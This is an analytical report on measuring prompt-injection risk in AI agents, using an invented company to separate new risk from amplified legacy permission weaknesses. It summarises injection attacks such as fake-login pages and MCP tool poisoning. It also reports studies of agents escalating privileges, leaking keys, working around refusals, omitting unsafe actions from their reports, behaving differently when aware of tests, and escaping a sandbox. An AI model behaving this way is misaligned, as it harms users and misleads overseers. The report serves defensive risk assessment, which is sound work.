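Developers describe their safety tests in a system card, which they publish alongside a new model. Anthropic's cards have given unusually detailed figures for prompt injection. VentureBeat covered the February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 and the May card for Claude Opus 4.8, including the latter's table of browser tests. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, an unofficial summary, gives a result for Claude Mythos Preview from an outside benchmark that the security company Gray Swan ran with the UK AI Security Institute. The coding figures for June come from Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy's reading of the card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5.

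| Model | Test | Success per attempt |
|---|---|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding, 200 attempts | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Controlling a screen, no safeguards | 17.8% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Gray Swan benchmark | 0.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Browser, no safeguards | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Browser, no safeguards | 31.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Browser, with safeguards | 0.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, adaptive attacker | 2.09% |
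| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Coding, adaptive attacker | 0.41% |

Newer models generally do better on the same test. Anthropic states in its June card that Mythos 5 had the best result so far on Gray Swan's benchmark. But the choice of test can matter more than the model. Mythos Preview's rate was about 60 times higher in the browser than on Gray Swan's benchmark. Safeguards reduced Opus 4.8's browser rate by a similar factor, so a company can rely on the 0.5% figure only if the same safeguards run in its own deployment.

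OpenAI's figures are hard to compare with these. According to VentureBeat, the April 2026 card for GPT-5.5 covered known attacks on connectors and gave a robustness score, where higher is better. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes a low failure rate for attacks typed directly into the chat and higher rates for attacks that arrive through tools and outside content, which are the kind Brackwater's agent faces.

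These results also go out of date within months. Anthropic's November card for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 again has a section on prompt injection in agents, according to the contents list in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026). A buyer should look up the figure for the exact version it plans to use, on the test closest to its own setup.

### From a rate to a yearly probability

A success rate per attempt doesn't show how likely a hijack is in a year, because that also depends on how often attackers try. If every attempt has the same chance $p$ and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

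$$P = 1 - (1 - p)^n$$

The term $(1-p)^n$ is the chance that all the attempts fail. Suppose strangers make 50 attempts a year on Brackwater's agent, an invented figure. At 0.1% per attempt, the probability of at least one hijack in a year is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰ = 0.049, which is the hijack figure of about 0.05 in Brackwater's attack graph. At 1% it is 0.39, and at 5.9% it is 0.95. Mythos Preview's two rates are 0.1% and 5.9%, so a company could describe the same model as fairly safe or as almost certain to be hijacked within a year.

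The number of attempts, $n$, matters just as much. With 500 attempts instead of 50, a success rate of 0.1% per attempt also gives a 0.39 probability of at least one successful hijack. Hardly anyone has measured $n$, although developers spend a lot on measuring the success rate, $p$.

Both numbers also have to use the same unit. AgentRedBench's 32% for Sonnet 4.6 is the share of scenarios in which at least one of up to five tries worked. If Brackwater counts each email as an attempt, it needs the success rate per email. That rate would be about 7% if the five tries were independent, but they almost certainly were not.

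### Why attempts are not independent

The formula can be badly wrong, as the tests of Opus 4.6 on screen control show. A single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would pass 78% by the eighth attempt and be practically 100% long before the 200th, but the measured rate after 200 attempts was only 78.6%. Dingeto and Leeney's replayed payloads show the same pattern. A payload that works in 55% of scenarios should succeed at least once in 91% of them after three independent tries, but the measured figure was 69%.

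This is probably because the chance of success varies from case to case. Some combinations of payload, task and model work nearly every time and others nearly never, so repeating a failed attack mostly produces another failure. An average rate doesn't show this variation. Suppose Brackwater's model resists every attack in nine years out of ten, and in the tenth an update introduces a weakness that lets 1% of attacks through. The average rate is still 0.1%, but the yearly probability of a hijack is 0.1 × 0.39 = 0.039, instead of 0.049 with a constant rate. If the bad year comes once in a hundred years and 10% of attacks get through, the probability falls to about 0.01. The expected number of successful attacks is 0.05 a year in all three cases, but in the last two they are concentrated in fewer years.

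Variation of this kind makes the formula overestimate the risk, but attackers' learning has the opposite effect. An attacker who finds out why an email failed improves the next one, and an attacker who finds a working payload can sell it or use it on every company with a similar agent. A low success rate measured with fixed payloads can therefore greatly understate the chance that the fiftieth attempt succeeds. The formula is adequate for a rough figure, but a better test would measure the curve directly by giving an adaptive attacker 50 attempts and recording how often at least one succeeds.

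### How many clean tests are enough

If Brackwater runs 300 attacks and none works, the true success rate of the attacks may still be above zero. An agent with a true rate of 1% would pass such a test about one time in twenty. The highest rate compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the value of $p$ that solves $(1-p)^N = 0.05$, where $N$ is the number of tests. This value is close to $3/N$, so statisticians call this the rule of three. Dingeto and Leeney use it for their filter, which raised no false alarms on 110 harmless texts but could still have a true false-alarm rate as high as 2.7%.

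| Tests without a success | Highest compatible rate | Yearly probability at that rate, with 50 attempts |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 30 | 9.5% | 0.99 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 0.39 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.049 |

After 300 clean tests, Brackwater can rule out very little about the coming year. It would need about 3,000 clean tests to support the 0.1% rate that the example assumes, and a single successful hijack among them would raise the upper limit to about 0.16%.

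Many published hijack rates of zero are based on far fewer tests. Databricks resisted all 25 payloads for several of the hijack techniques, which is consistent with a true hijack rate of up to 11% for each technique. Only one attack succeeded across all 150 of its hijack tests, but the upper limit on the pooled rate is still about 3%.

Even these limits hold only if the tests are independent and resemble future attacks. Running one email 3,000 times would show very precisely how often that email hijacks the agent, but almost nothing about other emails. If Brackwater writes 300 different payloads and runs each ten times, the effective number of tests is between 300 and 3,000, and closer to 300 if repeated runs of the same payload nearly always end the same way.

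### Experiments that change only how the agent is connected

Most benchmarks compare models. A more useful test of added exposure keeps the model, task and attack fixed and changes only how the agent connects to other systems.

*From Monoliths to Swarms* (Malla and Siby, August 2026) compares two versions of an agent system. In one, a single agent had all the tools. In the other, a team of specialized agents shared the same tools and passed work to one another, and only one of them could read the user's saved passwords. In the fake-login attack, an email links to a shop whose page imitates an Amazon sign-in form, and the attack succeeds if the agent enters the user's real Amazon password. In the fake-fix attack, the checkout page shows an error, and a forum post recommends uploading a file that contains the user's login tokens.

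| Model | Fake login, one agent | Fake login, team | Fake fix, one agent | Fake fix, team |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 100% | 53% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% | 100% | 6% | 58% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 92% | 75% | 47% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11% | 69% | 58% | 67% |

GPT-5.4's failure rate on the fake login jumped from 11% to 69%. Malla and Siby attribute such failures to lost context. The shopping agent asks the password agent for the Amazon password, and the password agent accepts the request without checking which site will receive the password.

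Each percentage in the table pools only 36 runs, 12 under each of three conditions: normal instructions, instructions with extra security warnings, and an added planning step. On the fake login, the single GPT-5.4 agent leaked the password in 4 of 36 runs and the team in 25, with 95% intervals of roughly 4–25% and 53–82%, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference. The gap varies between conditions. With normal instructions, the single agent leaked the password in none of 12 runs and the team in 11. With the planning step, the figures were 4 and 7, a difference that could easily be luck. All these runs used the same email and the same fake page, so they can't show how GPT-5.4 would handle a different trick.

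The other models don't support a general rule that teams are less secure. Three of them fell for the fake login almost every time in either setup. GPT-5.2 did better as a team on the fake fix, but partly because team members often stopped after wrongly concluding that they lacked a tool. An agent can also avoid an attack because it never sees the planted text, so Malla and Siby record whether the agent saw it. GPT-5.2 leaked the tokens in 61% of all fake-fix runs, but in 77% of the runs where it came across the forum post. Any company that runs its own tests should also record whether the agent saw the planted text.

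*Breaking the Protocol* (Maloyan and Namiot, January 2026) compared tools connected through MCP with the same tools called directly. It concerns the protocol's design rather than known bugs in particular MCP software. Across 847 scenarios, attacks succeeded 26.4% of the time with direct calls and 52.8% with MCP. The success rate rose from 31.2% to 47.8% for instructions hidden in retrieved data, from 28.4% to 52.1% for manipulated tool responses, and from 19.7% to 61.3% for attacks that spread from one server to another.

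The study's headline claim is an increase of 23–41%, but its table shows increases of 16.6 to 41.6 percentage points. A fourth type of attack, in which an MCP server sends the model a request to generate text, worked 67.2% of the time, but it has no counterpart without MCP, so it can't be used to measure amplification. The overall figure of 52.8% is also slightly unclear, because the three types with a baseline average 53.7%. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (Maloyan, 2026), a doctoral thesis that restates the same data, gives the 53.7% average and the corrected range. It also cautions that the rates apply to the particular agents and configurations in the study.

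The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, all from 2024, and no independent team appears to have repeated the comparison, so MCP may not double the success rate for a current model. The finding that attacks succeed more often when the agent has more connections may be more durable. With one server under the attacker's control, the success rate was 47.8% when that was the agent's only server and 78.3% when the agent had five. Requiring the user's approval before data moved between servers cut the success rate of attacks that spread between them from 61.3% to 31.7%, while the share of tasks completed fell from 94.2% to 87.4%.

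### Running the test at Brackwater

None of these rates applies directly to Brackwater, which has its own instructions, tools, filters and customers. AgentRedBench used imitation products and scenarios chosen because they worked on one model. The system cards describe tasks such as coding and web browsing, with safeguards that another company may not have.

Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cites Anthropic's own audits, which found that awareness of being tested shaped a choice by Claude Mythos 5.2 in 43% of transcripts. Those audits covered behaviour in general, and cheema criticizes Anthropic for barely estimating which way the awareness pushes the results. But a model that is more careful in obvious tests would be hijacked more often in real use than in those tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6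 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that observing no failures in its alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

Brackwater should therefore attack its own agent through the real connections. Test emails should pass through the real mail server and spam filter, and the agent should have the same model version, instructions, tools and permissions as in daily use. The database should be a copy with invented customers and identical permissions, because the agent can write to every table and a successful attack on the real one could destroy customer records. Testing on the copy gives almost the same information. The mail server should deliver the test agent's replies only to the testers. Afterward, the team can repeat a few of the attacks on the live system with planted records, while someone who can switch the agent off watches.

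Testers need written limits, especially when they attack someone else's service. Wang and colleagues, for instance, did not try to take over the commercial providers' computers or reach third parties' data.

A sensible exercise has an adaptive phase and a fixed phase. In the adaptive phase, people and an attacking model get a set number of attempts to reach the goal, and the team records every attempt, including failures. In the fixed phase, the company reuses those payloads as a test set and reruns it whenever it changes the model, the instructions or the tools. For each run, the log should show whether the agent read the payload, which tools it called, whether data left the company, whether it answered the customer properly, and whether anyone noticed. Running the set with both the engineer's account and a restricted one would show how much of the damage depends on the old permissions.

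To measure how much exposure the agent adds, Brackwater needs the same figure for its support staff. That figure will always be rougher, because twelve people can't answer 3,000 test emails without noticing the test. Brackwater would have to rely on a short exercise and its records of past phishing tests.

Suppose the exercise produces 3 successes in 3,000 varied attacks. The estimated rate is 0.1%, as the example assumes, but the 95% interval is about 0.02% to 0.29%. At 50 attempts a year, that means a hijack probability between 0.01 and 0.14. More testing would narrow that range but wouldn't measure how many attempts occur each year. Brackwater can start counting attempts by searching its incoming mail for text that addresses the agent instead of the staff. The count will miss the best-disguised attacks, which are also the most likely to work.

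## Separating new AI risk from amplified old weaknesses

Suppose Brackwater's tests show that a stranger can hijack the agent and make it send out the payment table. The company could switch to a model that is harder to hijack, limit what the engineer's existing database account can access, or give the agent its own account. To choose well, it needs to know how much of the risk comes from the agent alone, how much from the engineer's account alone, and how much requires both.

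### Three classes of risk

A company can sort its risk by asking what would disappear if it changed one thing at a time:

- Baseline risk was there before the agent and would still be there without it.
- Amplification needs both the agent and a legacy weakness, so it disappears if the company removes the agent or fixes the weakness.
- New risk is the part of the added exposure that remains after the company has fixed every legacy weakness.

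Whether a risk is new or amplified depends on whether the weakness behind it existed before the agent, not on how modern the attack looks. Prompt injection is a recent technique, but a theft that works only because of an engineer's old permissions is amplification. Companies have created over-permissioned accounts for decades, but if somebody creates one specially for the agent, the risk it causes is new to the company because the account did not exist before. Much of the disagreement about whether agents bring "new" risk comes from confusing a new kind of attack with a risk that is new to one organization.

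### Four measurements instead of two

Separating the classes takes a two-by-two design, which measures risk with and without the agent, both while the weakness is present and after it is fixed. The table shows invented yearly probabilities that somebody steals Brackwater's payment table. The figures for the broad role come from the earlier attack paths, with 0.059 rounded to 0.06. The narrow role limits the engineer's account to the three support tables.

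| | Narrow role | Broad role | Effect of the broad role |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No agent | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Agent | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Effect of the agent | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

Some risk remains with the narrow role and no agent, because a thief can still target the database administrator. Adding the agent raises the risk by 0.01 even with the narrow role, because a hijacked agent could email the finance manager from the company's own address and ask for the payment data.

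Write $R_{aw}$ for the risk, where $a$ is 1 if the agent is connected and $w$ is 1 if the weakness is present. The added exposure then splits into two parts:

$$\underbrace{R_{11} - R_{01}}_{\text{added exposure}} = \underbrace{(R_{10} - R_{00})}_{\text{new risk}} + \underbrace{(R_{11} - R_{10} - R_{01} + R_{00})}_{\text{amplification}}$$

With Brackwater's figures, this is 0.04 = 0.01 + 0.03. The last bracket, 0.03, is the interaction term, which measures how much more risk the agent adds when the weakness is present. The total risk of 0.06 consists of 0.02 baseline risk, 0.01 new risk and 0.03 amplification.

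Narrowing the role would save 0.04 a year, and so would removing the agent. Doing both would save 0.05, not 0.08, because each change removes the same 0.03 of amplification. If the database team and the AI team each report a saving of 0.04, both are right, but adding their figures would count that 0.03 twice.

Brackwater can estimate the two figures with the agent by running the same attacks against both versions of the account. The two figures without the agent must come from the attack graph and past phishing tests. Errors in all four figures affect the interaction term. If each figure had an independent standard error of 0.005, the interaction term's standard error would be 0.01, and its 95% interval would run from about 0.01 to 0.05. In practice the errors partly cancel, because a wrong guess about phishing shifts several of the figures in the same direction.

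### Differences, ratios and negative amplification

The size of an interaction also depends on whether risks are compared as ratios or differences, as *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* explains for medical studies. Suppose the risk with the agent and the broad role were 0.04 instead of 0.06. The agent would then double the risk under either role, so comparing ratios would show no interaction. But the agent would add 0.02 to the risk with the broad role and 0.01 with the narrow one, so comparing differences would show an amplification of 0.01. Differences are the better choice for a budget, because a company's losses depend on the number of thefts and not on the ratio between two probabilities.

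The interaction can also be negative. A badly secured company might have a yearly theft probability of 0.90 without the agent and 0.92 with it. If fixing the old weakness lowers these figures to 0.01 and 0.05, the agent adds 0.04 instead of 0.02, although the company is far safer. The old weakness had hidden part of the agent's effect, because attackers who can already get in rarely need another way. A company that measures only its current state could therefore conclude that the agent is harmless and miss the larger effect it will have once the old weakness is fixed.

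Across many agents, the average amplification depends on how common the weakness is. If Brackwater had ten agents like this one and only three of them ran on over-permissioned accounts, the average added exposure per agent would be 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.03 = 0.019. Slightly less than half of that would be amplification, compared with three quarters for the single agent.

### Several old weaknesses at once

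Companies rarely have just one legacy weakness. Suppose Brackwater's mail server has a filter that blocks messages containing card numbers, but somebody switched it off for automated accounts years ago. Switching it back on would stop the hijacked agent from emailing the payment table. But the agent's broad role would still let it copy the table into an order note that the attacker can read on the website. For simplicity, assume the filter makes no difference to a thief who doesn't use the agent.

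With the broad role and no filter, the agent adds 0.04. Restoring the filter alone reduces this to 0.02, and narrowing the role reduces it to 0.01 whether or not the filter is restored. How much amplification each fix removes therefore depends on which is applied first.

| Order of fixes | Removed by narrowing the role | Removed by restoring the filter |
|---|---:|---:|
| Role first | 0.03 | 0.00 |
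| Filter first | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Average of both orders | 0.02 | 0.01 |

Epidemiologists have the same problem when they divide cases of a disease among its causes. *Partitioning the population attributable fraction for a sequential chain of effects* describes a study of chronic cough in which smoking accounted for 41.2% of cases, and smoking and workplace dust together for 51.2%. If smoking is counted first, dust accounts for only 10.0%. Dust would probably account for more if it were counted first, because some people have both exposures.

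*Revisiting sequential attributable fractions* (Ferguson, O'Connell and O'Donnell, 2020) shows that the order of the causes changes each cause's share of the total, but not the total itself. One solution is to average each cause's contribution over every possible order. This average is called the Shapley value in game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among the players. Two weaknesses have only two possible orders, but ten have about 3.6 million, so Ferguson and colleagues recommend sampling at least 1,000 orders at random.

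They also warn that removing one cause can change another, as when a better diet lowers blood pressure. The same can happen in security. If Brackwater restricts the engineer's account without asking what access they need, the engineer may start borrowing the database administrator's password. The calculation would then include a saving that the company never gets.

Shapley values are useful for dividing a total among its contributors, but they can mislead anyone choosing what to fix. *An Anchor-and-Propagate Scheme for Certified $O(n^2)$ Computation of Shapley Vectors* (2025) applies them to three devices that attackers compromise with probabilities of 1/2 (a web server), 1/3 and 1/6. The chance that attackers compromise at least one is 0.72, and the web server's share of this is 0.38. But completely securing only the web server would lower the total by just 0.28, because attackers could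 still compromise the other two.

In the two-by-two table, 0.03 of the rise from 0.01 to 0.06 occurs only when the agent and the broad role are both present. The Shapley value splits the whole rise equally, assigning 0.025 to each, which makes them look like two separate problems of equal size. Brackwater should therefore report the interaction term before dividing the rise between them.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* uses Shapley values to divide the effect of attackers' AI among the factors in its risk models. Because those factors are multiplied together, the calculation uses logarithms. If one factor doubles the risk and another triples it, their shares are 39% and 61%, whichever is applied first. These are shares of the logarithm of the sixfold increase, not of the extra losses.

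The size of the "new" class also depends on how many old weaknesses the company has found. If Brackwater knew only about the mail filter, it would restore the filter, see 0.02 remaining, and call all of it new. After discovering the broad role, it would reclassify half of that as amplification. Companies never find every old weakness, so their estimates of new risk will tend to be too high.

### The case that agents inherit old problems

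Cosgrove (2026) states one side of the debate bluntly in the title *AI agents don't create new risk. They inherit it*. The subtitle makes a different, more careful claim, that agents amplify existing risks through inherited access. An agent that only inherited risk would have an added exposure of zero, whereas Brackwater's agent triples the probability of theft without any change to the old account.

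A more defensible claim is that permissions matter more than the model. Lorica (2026) argues in *The model may not be your biggest risk* that a mediocre model with broad write access can be more dangerous than a better one with tight limits. Hengesbaugh quotes a Forbes article in *Thought for the week* that compares agents to other privileged accounts and calls them "a familiar problem in an unfamiliar form". On this view, security teams mostly need to apply practices they already know.

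The best numerical support comes from *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026), which classifies eleven published failures of AI agents. Seven were primarily failures of identity or authorization, two involved exhausted resources, and two fell outside authorization. Among the seven, one agent followed instructions from people who weren't its owner, and another accepted a false identity.

The failures come from *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), in which twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break agents that had email, chat, persistent memory and unrestricted ability to run commands on their own virtual machines. The eleven cases are illustrations, so "seven of eleven" does not estimate how often real deployments fail this way. The agents also ran on newly built machines with no legacy systems behind them, so none of the seven counts as amplification under the three-class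 test, because there was no old weakness to amplify.

The count also depends on judgement. Kodathala excludes one case from the count, classifying it as an owner taking a permitted destructive action. But according to Shapira and colleagues, the agent in that case deleted its owner's mail setup at the request of a non-owner, without the owner's knowledge. That sounds like an authorization failure too, which would raise the count from seven to eight.

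A bigger problem is that Kodathala's definition covers both new AI risks and old weaknesses. It includes cases in which an agent acted without a request from any authorized person because it trusted something, such as a message or a document. Prompt injection fits that description. The classification therefore supports intervening at authorization, but it doesn't show that the failures are old.

Kodathala's experiments support the same narrower conclusion. They test a gateway that checks who sent the latest message and whether that person may use the requested tool. The fully tested models refused between 38% and 100% of eight attack scenarios without the gateway, but no dangerous action got through for any of the 15 models when it was in place. Kodathala acknowledges that this follows immediately from a policy that denies non-owners the tools those actions require. Still, the gateway worked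 equally well for models with very different refusal rates.

Published software flaws give some further support to the view that AI risk is inherited from older weaknesses. In *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026) examined 2,888 flaws in 230 open-source AI components and asked whether an attacker needs the language model to exploit them. Only 116 flaws involved language models, and an attacker needed the model to exploit only 41 of those. The other 75 were mostly conventional mistakes, such as letting an outsider read files through a manipulated path. In an earlier dataset, the model was necessary for 11 of 1,229 flaws.

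These counts don't measure legacy weaknesses either. If Brackwater installed one of these components to run its agent, a conventional flaw in that component would be a new risk for Brackwater. The flaws that need the model are also more serious on average. Ma and colleagues found that 21 of the 41 (51.2%) were rated critical, a larger share than in any of their comparison groups, although the numbers are small. Nearly half of the 41 involve the old mistake of running untrusted code, but with code or an expression that the attacker gets the model to write.

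### The case that something is new

The opposing view is based on the model's tendency to follow instructions in text that nobody has authenticated. *Breaking Agent Backbones* (2025) describes such weaknesses as "insecure features rather than bugs to be patched", because the model is useful precisely because it can follow instructions in ordinary language. A company can secure every account it has and still have an agent that might follow instructions in a stranger's email.

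Shapira and colleagues similarly distinguish contingent failures, which better engineering could probably fix, from fundamental ones, which may require a different design. They consider prompt injection fundamental, but say that some problems have both contingent and fundamental parts. For example, an agent's lack of a private workspace is a contingent failure. If the agent gets a workspace and still posts confidential notes in a public channel because it doesn't track who can see what, that failure is fundamental.

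The amount of research on each kind of attack can't settle the dispute. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reviewed 85 papers and found that 66% dealt with attacks on the model's inputs, such as prompt injection, while only 4.7% dealt with the agent's later actions, including tool misuse and escapes from isolated environments. According to the review, this distribution matches real-world risk poorly. The review attributes agents' insecurity to weak isolation, which lets a failure in one layer spread to the next. That explanation fits amplification better than either extreme position.

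Another argument that agents add new risk involves no attacker. *Agent Meltdowns* (Jha, Triedman and colleagues, 2026) gave agents ordinary tasks and simulated common errors, such as a missing file, a broken web link or a denied permission. In 1,297 of 2,000 runs (65%), the agent did something unsafe of at least medium severity while trying to work around the error. In 406 successful runs without errors, the same method found one such action. The agents left about half of the unsafe behaviour out of their final reports.

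In one run, a website repeatedly refused an agent's requests, and the agent kept widening its search. It found the site owner's résumé, took the email address from it and sent the owner an unsolicited request for the missing file. Nobody had injected an instruction, and the behavior didn't depend on a misconfigured account. Narrowing permissions might limit the damage, but the tendency to persist after refusals comes from the agent.

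The 65% figure covers only runs in which an error occurred, so estimating a yearly risk requires the number of errors per year. The study also has no human comparison. Staff work around obstacles too, sometimes by sharing passwords or copying files to private accounts. Unless Brackwater knows how often its staff would have done something similar, it can't count all of the agent's unsafe behaviour as added exposure.

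### Hard cases for both sides

An account may have a dangerous permission it doesn't need, yet cause no harm until an AI agent arrives because no human ever misused it. If the yearly probability of harm was zero without the agent and would be zero again without the permission, then all of the harm is amplification. Removing either the agent or the permission would have prevented the harm, so it isn't useful to ask which one "really" caused it.

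However, a clean record, like a short run of clean red-team tests, is weak evidence that the probability was zero. Ten years without an incident rule out only annual probabilities above about 26%, at 95% confidence, so Brackwater's engineer may have been lucky.

Jha and colleagues tested a similar case. In one scenario, an agent had to summarize a file that it lacked permission to read, on a machine where its account could become administrator without a password. The researchers recorded privilege escalation in 22 of 72 runs with GPT-5. The rate varied widely with the software around the model, from 1 of 18 runs with each of two systems to 14 of 18 with another.

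In another run they describe, the agent searched the machine, learned from a log that it had administrator rights, and used them to print every setting in its environment. The output included the researchers' OpenAI access key and the secret value from the protected file, which the agent had never opened.

Removing the administrator rights would have blocked that route, so part of the risk looks like amplification of an old weakness. But every run in this scenario had the excess permission, and no people attempted the task. The experiment therefore covers only one of the four combinations of agent or person, with or without the excess permission, which isn't enough to calculate the interaction.

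A permission that a person needs can be wrong for an agent. Brackwater's database administrator needs access to all 40 tables, so that account has no excess permission to remove. If the agent ran on that account, the three-class test would class the resulting risk as new. The company could remove most of that risk by giving the agent a separate account, without changing the model or the administrator's permissions. A new risk may therefore come from how the model is connected to existing permissions rather than from a fault in the model.

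Correct permissions are sometimes not enough. An authorized employee might ask an agent to process an invoice that contains hidden instructions. The right person has made the request and the agent has the right account. Kodathala accepts that checking identity doesn't help here, because the hidden instructions run under the employee's authority. The remaining defence is to restrict what the agent may do.

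In a simulated bank, Kodathala's gateway allowed payments only to known recipients. It blocked all seven of the attacker's actions that the models attempted, but it also blocked one legitimate payment to a new recipient, and the share of ordinary tasks that the agents completed fell from 100% to 80%. This challenges the view that agents have only inherited access problems, because they completed fewer ordinary tasks even with the right access rules.

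Accidental harm by an agent can also be hard to classify as a new AI risk, because people cause similar harm. The joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners gives the example of an agent that must maximize uptime and disables security updates to avoid restarts. The agent may need permission to manage updates, so removing excess permissions may not prevent this. But human administrators also postpone updates to avoid restarts, so the only new risk is any increase in how often this happens or how much harm it does. Similarly, MATRA's booking agent cancelled too many orders, but a tired employee can also write a bad database command.

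### Where the boundary disappears

In the joint guidance, the agencies take a third position, that "the distinction between AI and non-AI security risks increasingly disappears" as organizations build AI into their work. AI systems run on ordinary hardware and networks and constantly exchange information with other systems, so AI risks are hard to isolate. An agent's autonomy can also amplify conventional risks. The agencies conclude that organizations should manage AI within their existing security programmes instead of setting up a separate discipline.

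One example shows why an incident involving an AI agent can be hard to classify. A company gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, inherits the agent's privileges, then changes contracts and approves payments. The logs look normal because a trusted account carried out every action. An investigator could classify this as a supply-chain attack, excessive privilege, a confused deputy or an AI failure, and each label would be partly right.

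The agencies' advice on management is sensible, since a separate AI team could easily overlook the engineer's database account. But the classes can still be useful. The interaction term exists because some risk belongs to both the agent and the old system and has no natural division between them. The company can compare what happens when it changes the agent, the old system or the connection, even if nobody agrees on what to call the attack.

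The purchasing example would also be hard to classify from the company's records alone, because the attack would look the same in the logs whether the risk was new or amplified. The risk is new if the company granted the broad access when it launched the agent, but mostly amplified if the agent took over an account that already had too much access. The company therefore needs to know when it granted each permission and why.

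### Choosing what to fix

The classification is mainly useful for deciding where to spend money. The table compares Brackwater's options, using the invented figures from the two-by-two design and assuming a new model that would halve successful hijacks.

| Change | Part that changes | Yearly probability of theft | Reduction |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| None | – | 0.060 | – |
| Use the more resistant model | Agent | 0.040 | 0.020 |
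| Give the agent its own narrow account | Connection | 0.030 | 0.030 |
| Narrow the engineer's account | Old system | 0.020 | 0.040 |
| Remove the agent | Agent | 0.020 | 0.040 |
| Narrow the account and use the new model | Both | 0.015 | 0.045 |

Giving the agent its own account removes the amplification but leaves the engineer's account as a target for phishing. Narrowing the permissions on the engineer's account addresses both problems and lets Brackwater keep its agent, but it may take longer, because other programs might depend on those permissions and would stop working. The company could move the agent to its own account this week and spend the next month finding out what the engineer's account is used for.

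If most of the added exposure were new risk, cleaning up old accounts would achieve little, and Brackwater would have to improve the model, restrict the agent's actions or remove the agent. If most of the total exposure were baseline risk, postponing the launch would barely help, and the security budget should go to the weaknesses attackers could already exploit.

The company should repeat the comparison when it updates the model. Jha and colleagues found that five of their 13 types of unsafe behaviour became more frequent with newer and larger OpenAI models, so an upgrade that reduces hijacks could still increase accidental damage.

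The value of each fix also depends on which others are in place. The more resistant model reduces the yearly probability of theft by 0.020 if Brackwater does nothing else, but by only 0.005 if Brackwater has already narrowed the engineer's account access. Brackwater should work out how far it can narrow that access before agreeing to pay more for the model.

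## What incident records show

Red-team tests don't measure how often strangers will attack Brackwater's agent or what a theft would cost. Records of incidents at other companies could help estimate both, but they are incomplete. Thousands of AI incident reports now exist, but most omit the details needed to determine what the agent contributed, and nobody knows how many agents ran without an incident over the same period.

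### What a usable record contains

Suppose somebody does steal Brackwater's payment table through the agent. Other companies could learn from the theft if the report gave five facts:

- the entry point, here the support mailbox;
- the acting identity, here the engineer's database account;
- the weakness the attacker used, here an account with access to all 40 tables and a model that followed instructions in an email;
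- the role of the agent, meaning what it did that ordinary software would not have done;
- the loss, including the cost of the response.

*Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026), which draws on 23 experts from universities and industry, proposes 17 items to record about a compromised agent. Several come in pairs, one for what the design allowed and one for what happened. For example, a report would list the tools available to the agent and the tools it called, with the exact inputs and responses. It would also record how independently the agent could act and did act, since a person may have approved the harmful step.

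| What other companies need to know | Items in the proposal that help |
|---|---|
| Entry point | Message histories, origin of outside data |
| Acting identity | Agent's identity, login tokens, chain of delegation |
| Weakness used | Trust boundaries and available tools, in part |
| Role of the agent | Tools called, independence in practice, reasoning text |
| Loss | None |

The list describes the agent, so it has no item for what the victim lost. It also omits the number of agents the victim runs, which is needed to calculate a rate.

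Much of this evidence disappears quickly. An attacker's text may exist only in the agent's context (the text the model can read during a run), and a company that doesn't save the context can't recover it. The EU's AI Act requires companies to keep logs of high-risk AI systems for at least six months, but it doesn't specify that the logs must cover tool calls, changes to memory or delegation. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that six months may be too short if an attacker plants instructions in an agent's memory gradually.

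The Act's duty to report serious incidents has a larger gap, because it applies only when harm occurs. If Brackwater's staff notice a hijacked agent before any data leaves, the duty doesn't apply, although the attempt would reveal as much about the entry point as a successful attack. European aviation rules show that broader reporting is possible. They combine compulsory and voluntary reporting, remove identifying details, and protect the people who report from punishment.

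Fuller reports also have drawbacks, because the logs they require can contain personal data and trade secrets. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that someone might attack a company just to force it to disclose this information, and they suggest publishing broad categories instead of narratives. Categories would be enough to count how often excess permissions play a part, but probably not enough for another company to find the same weakness in its own systems.

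Many current records are far less detailed. The OECD's *Autonomous AI Agents Cause Data Breaches and Accelerate Cyberattacks* (2026), an entry in its AI incident monitor, has an AI-generated summary. The entry combines harm from agents that companies run themselves with attacks in which criminals use agents to exploit software flaws. Only the first kind is relevant to the risk a company takes on by connecting an agent.

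The same confusion can arise with a single, well-described event. Cyera's *The Helpful Agent Problem Part III* (2026) recounts OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026 that agents in an internal evaluation had escaped their isolated environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Because OpenAI was running the agents, the incident was a change in the attackers Hugging Face faced, which a measurement of Hugging Face's own agents should hold constant.

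### The agent's role in four cases

A simple test of an agent's role in an incident is to imagine ordinary software in its place, with the same connections and permissions. The agent was necessary if the attack would then have failed, contributory if the attack would still have worked but been harder or done less damage, and incidental if nothing would have changed. These labels describe a single incident, whereas baseline risk, amplification and new risk are parts of a yearly probability.

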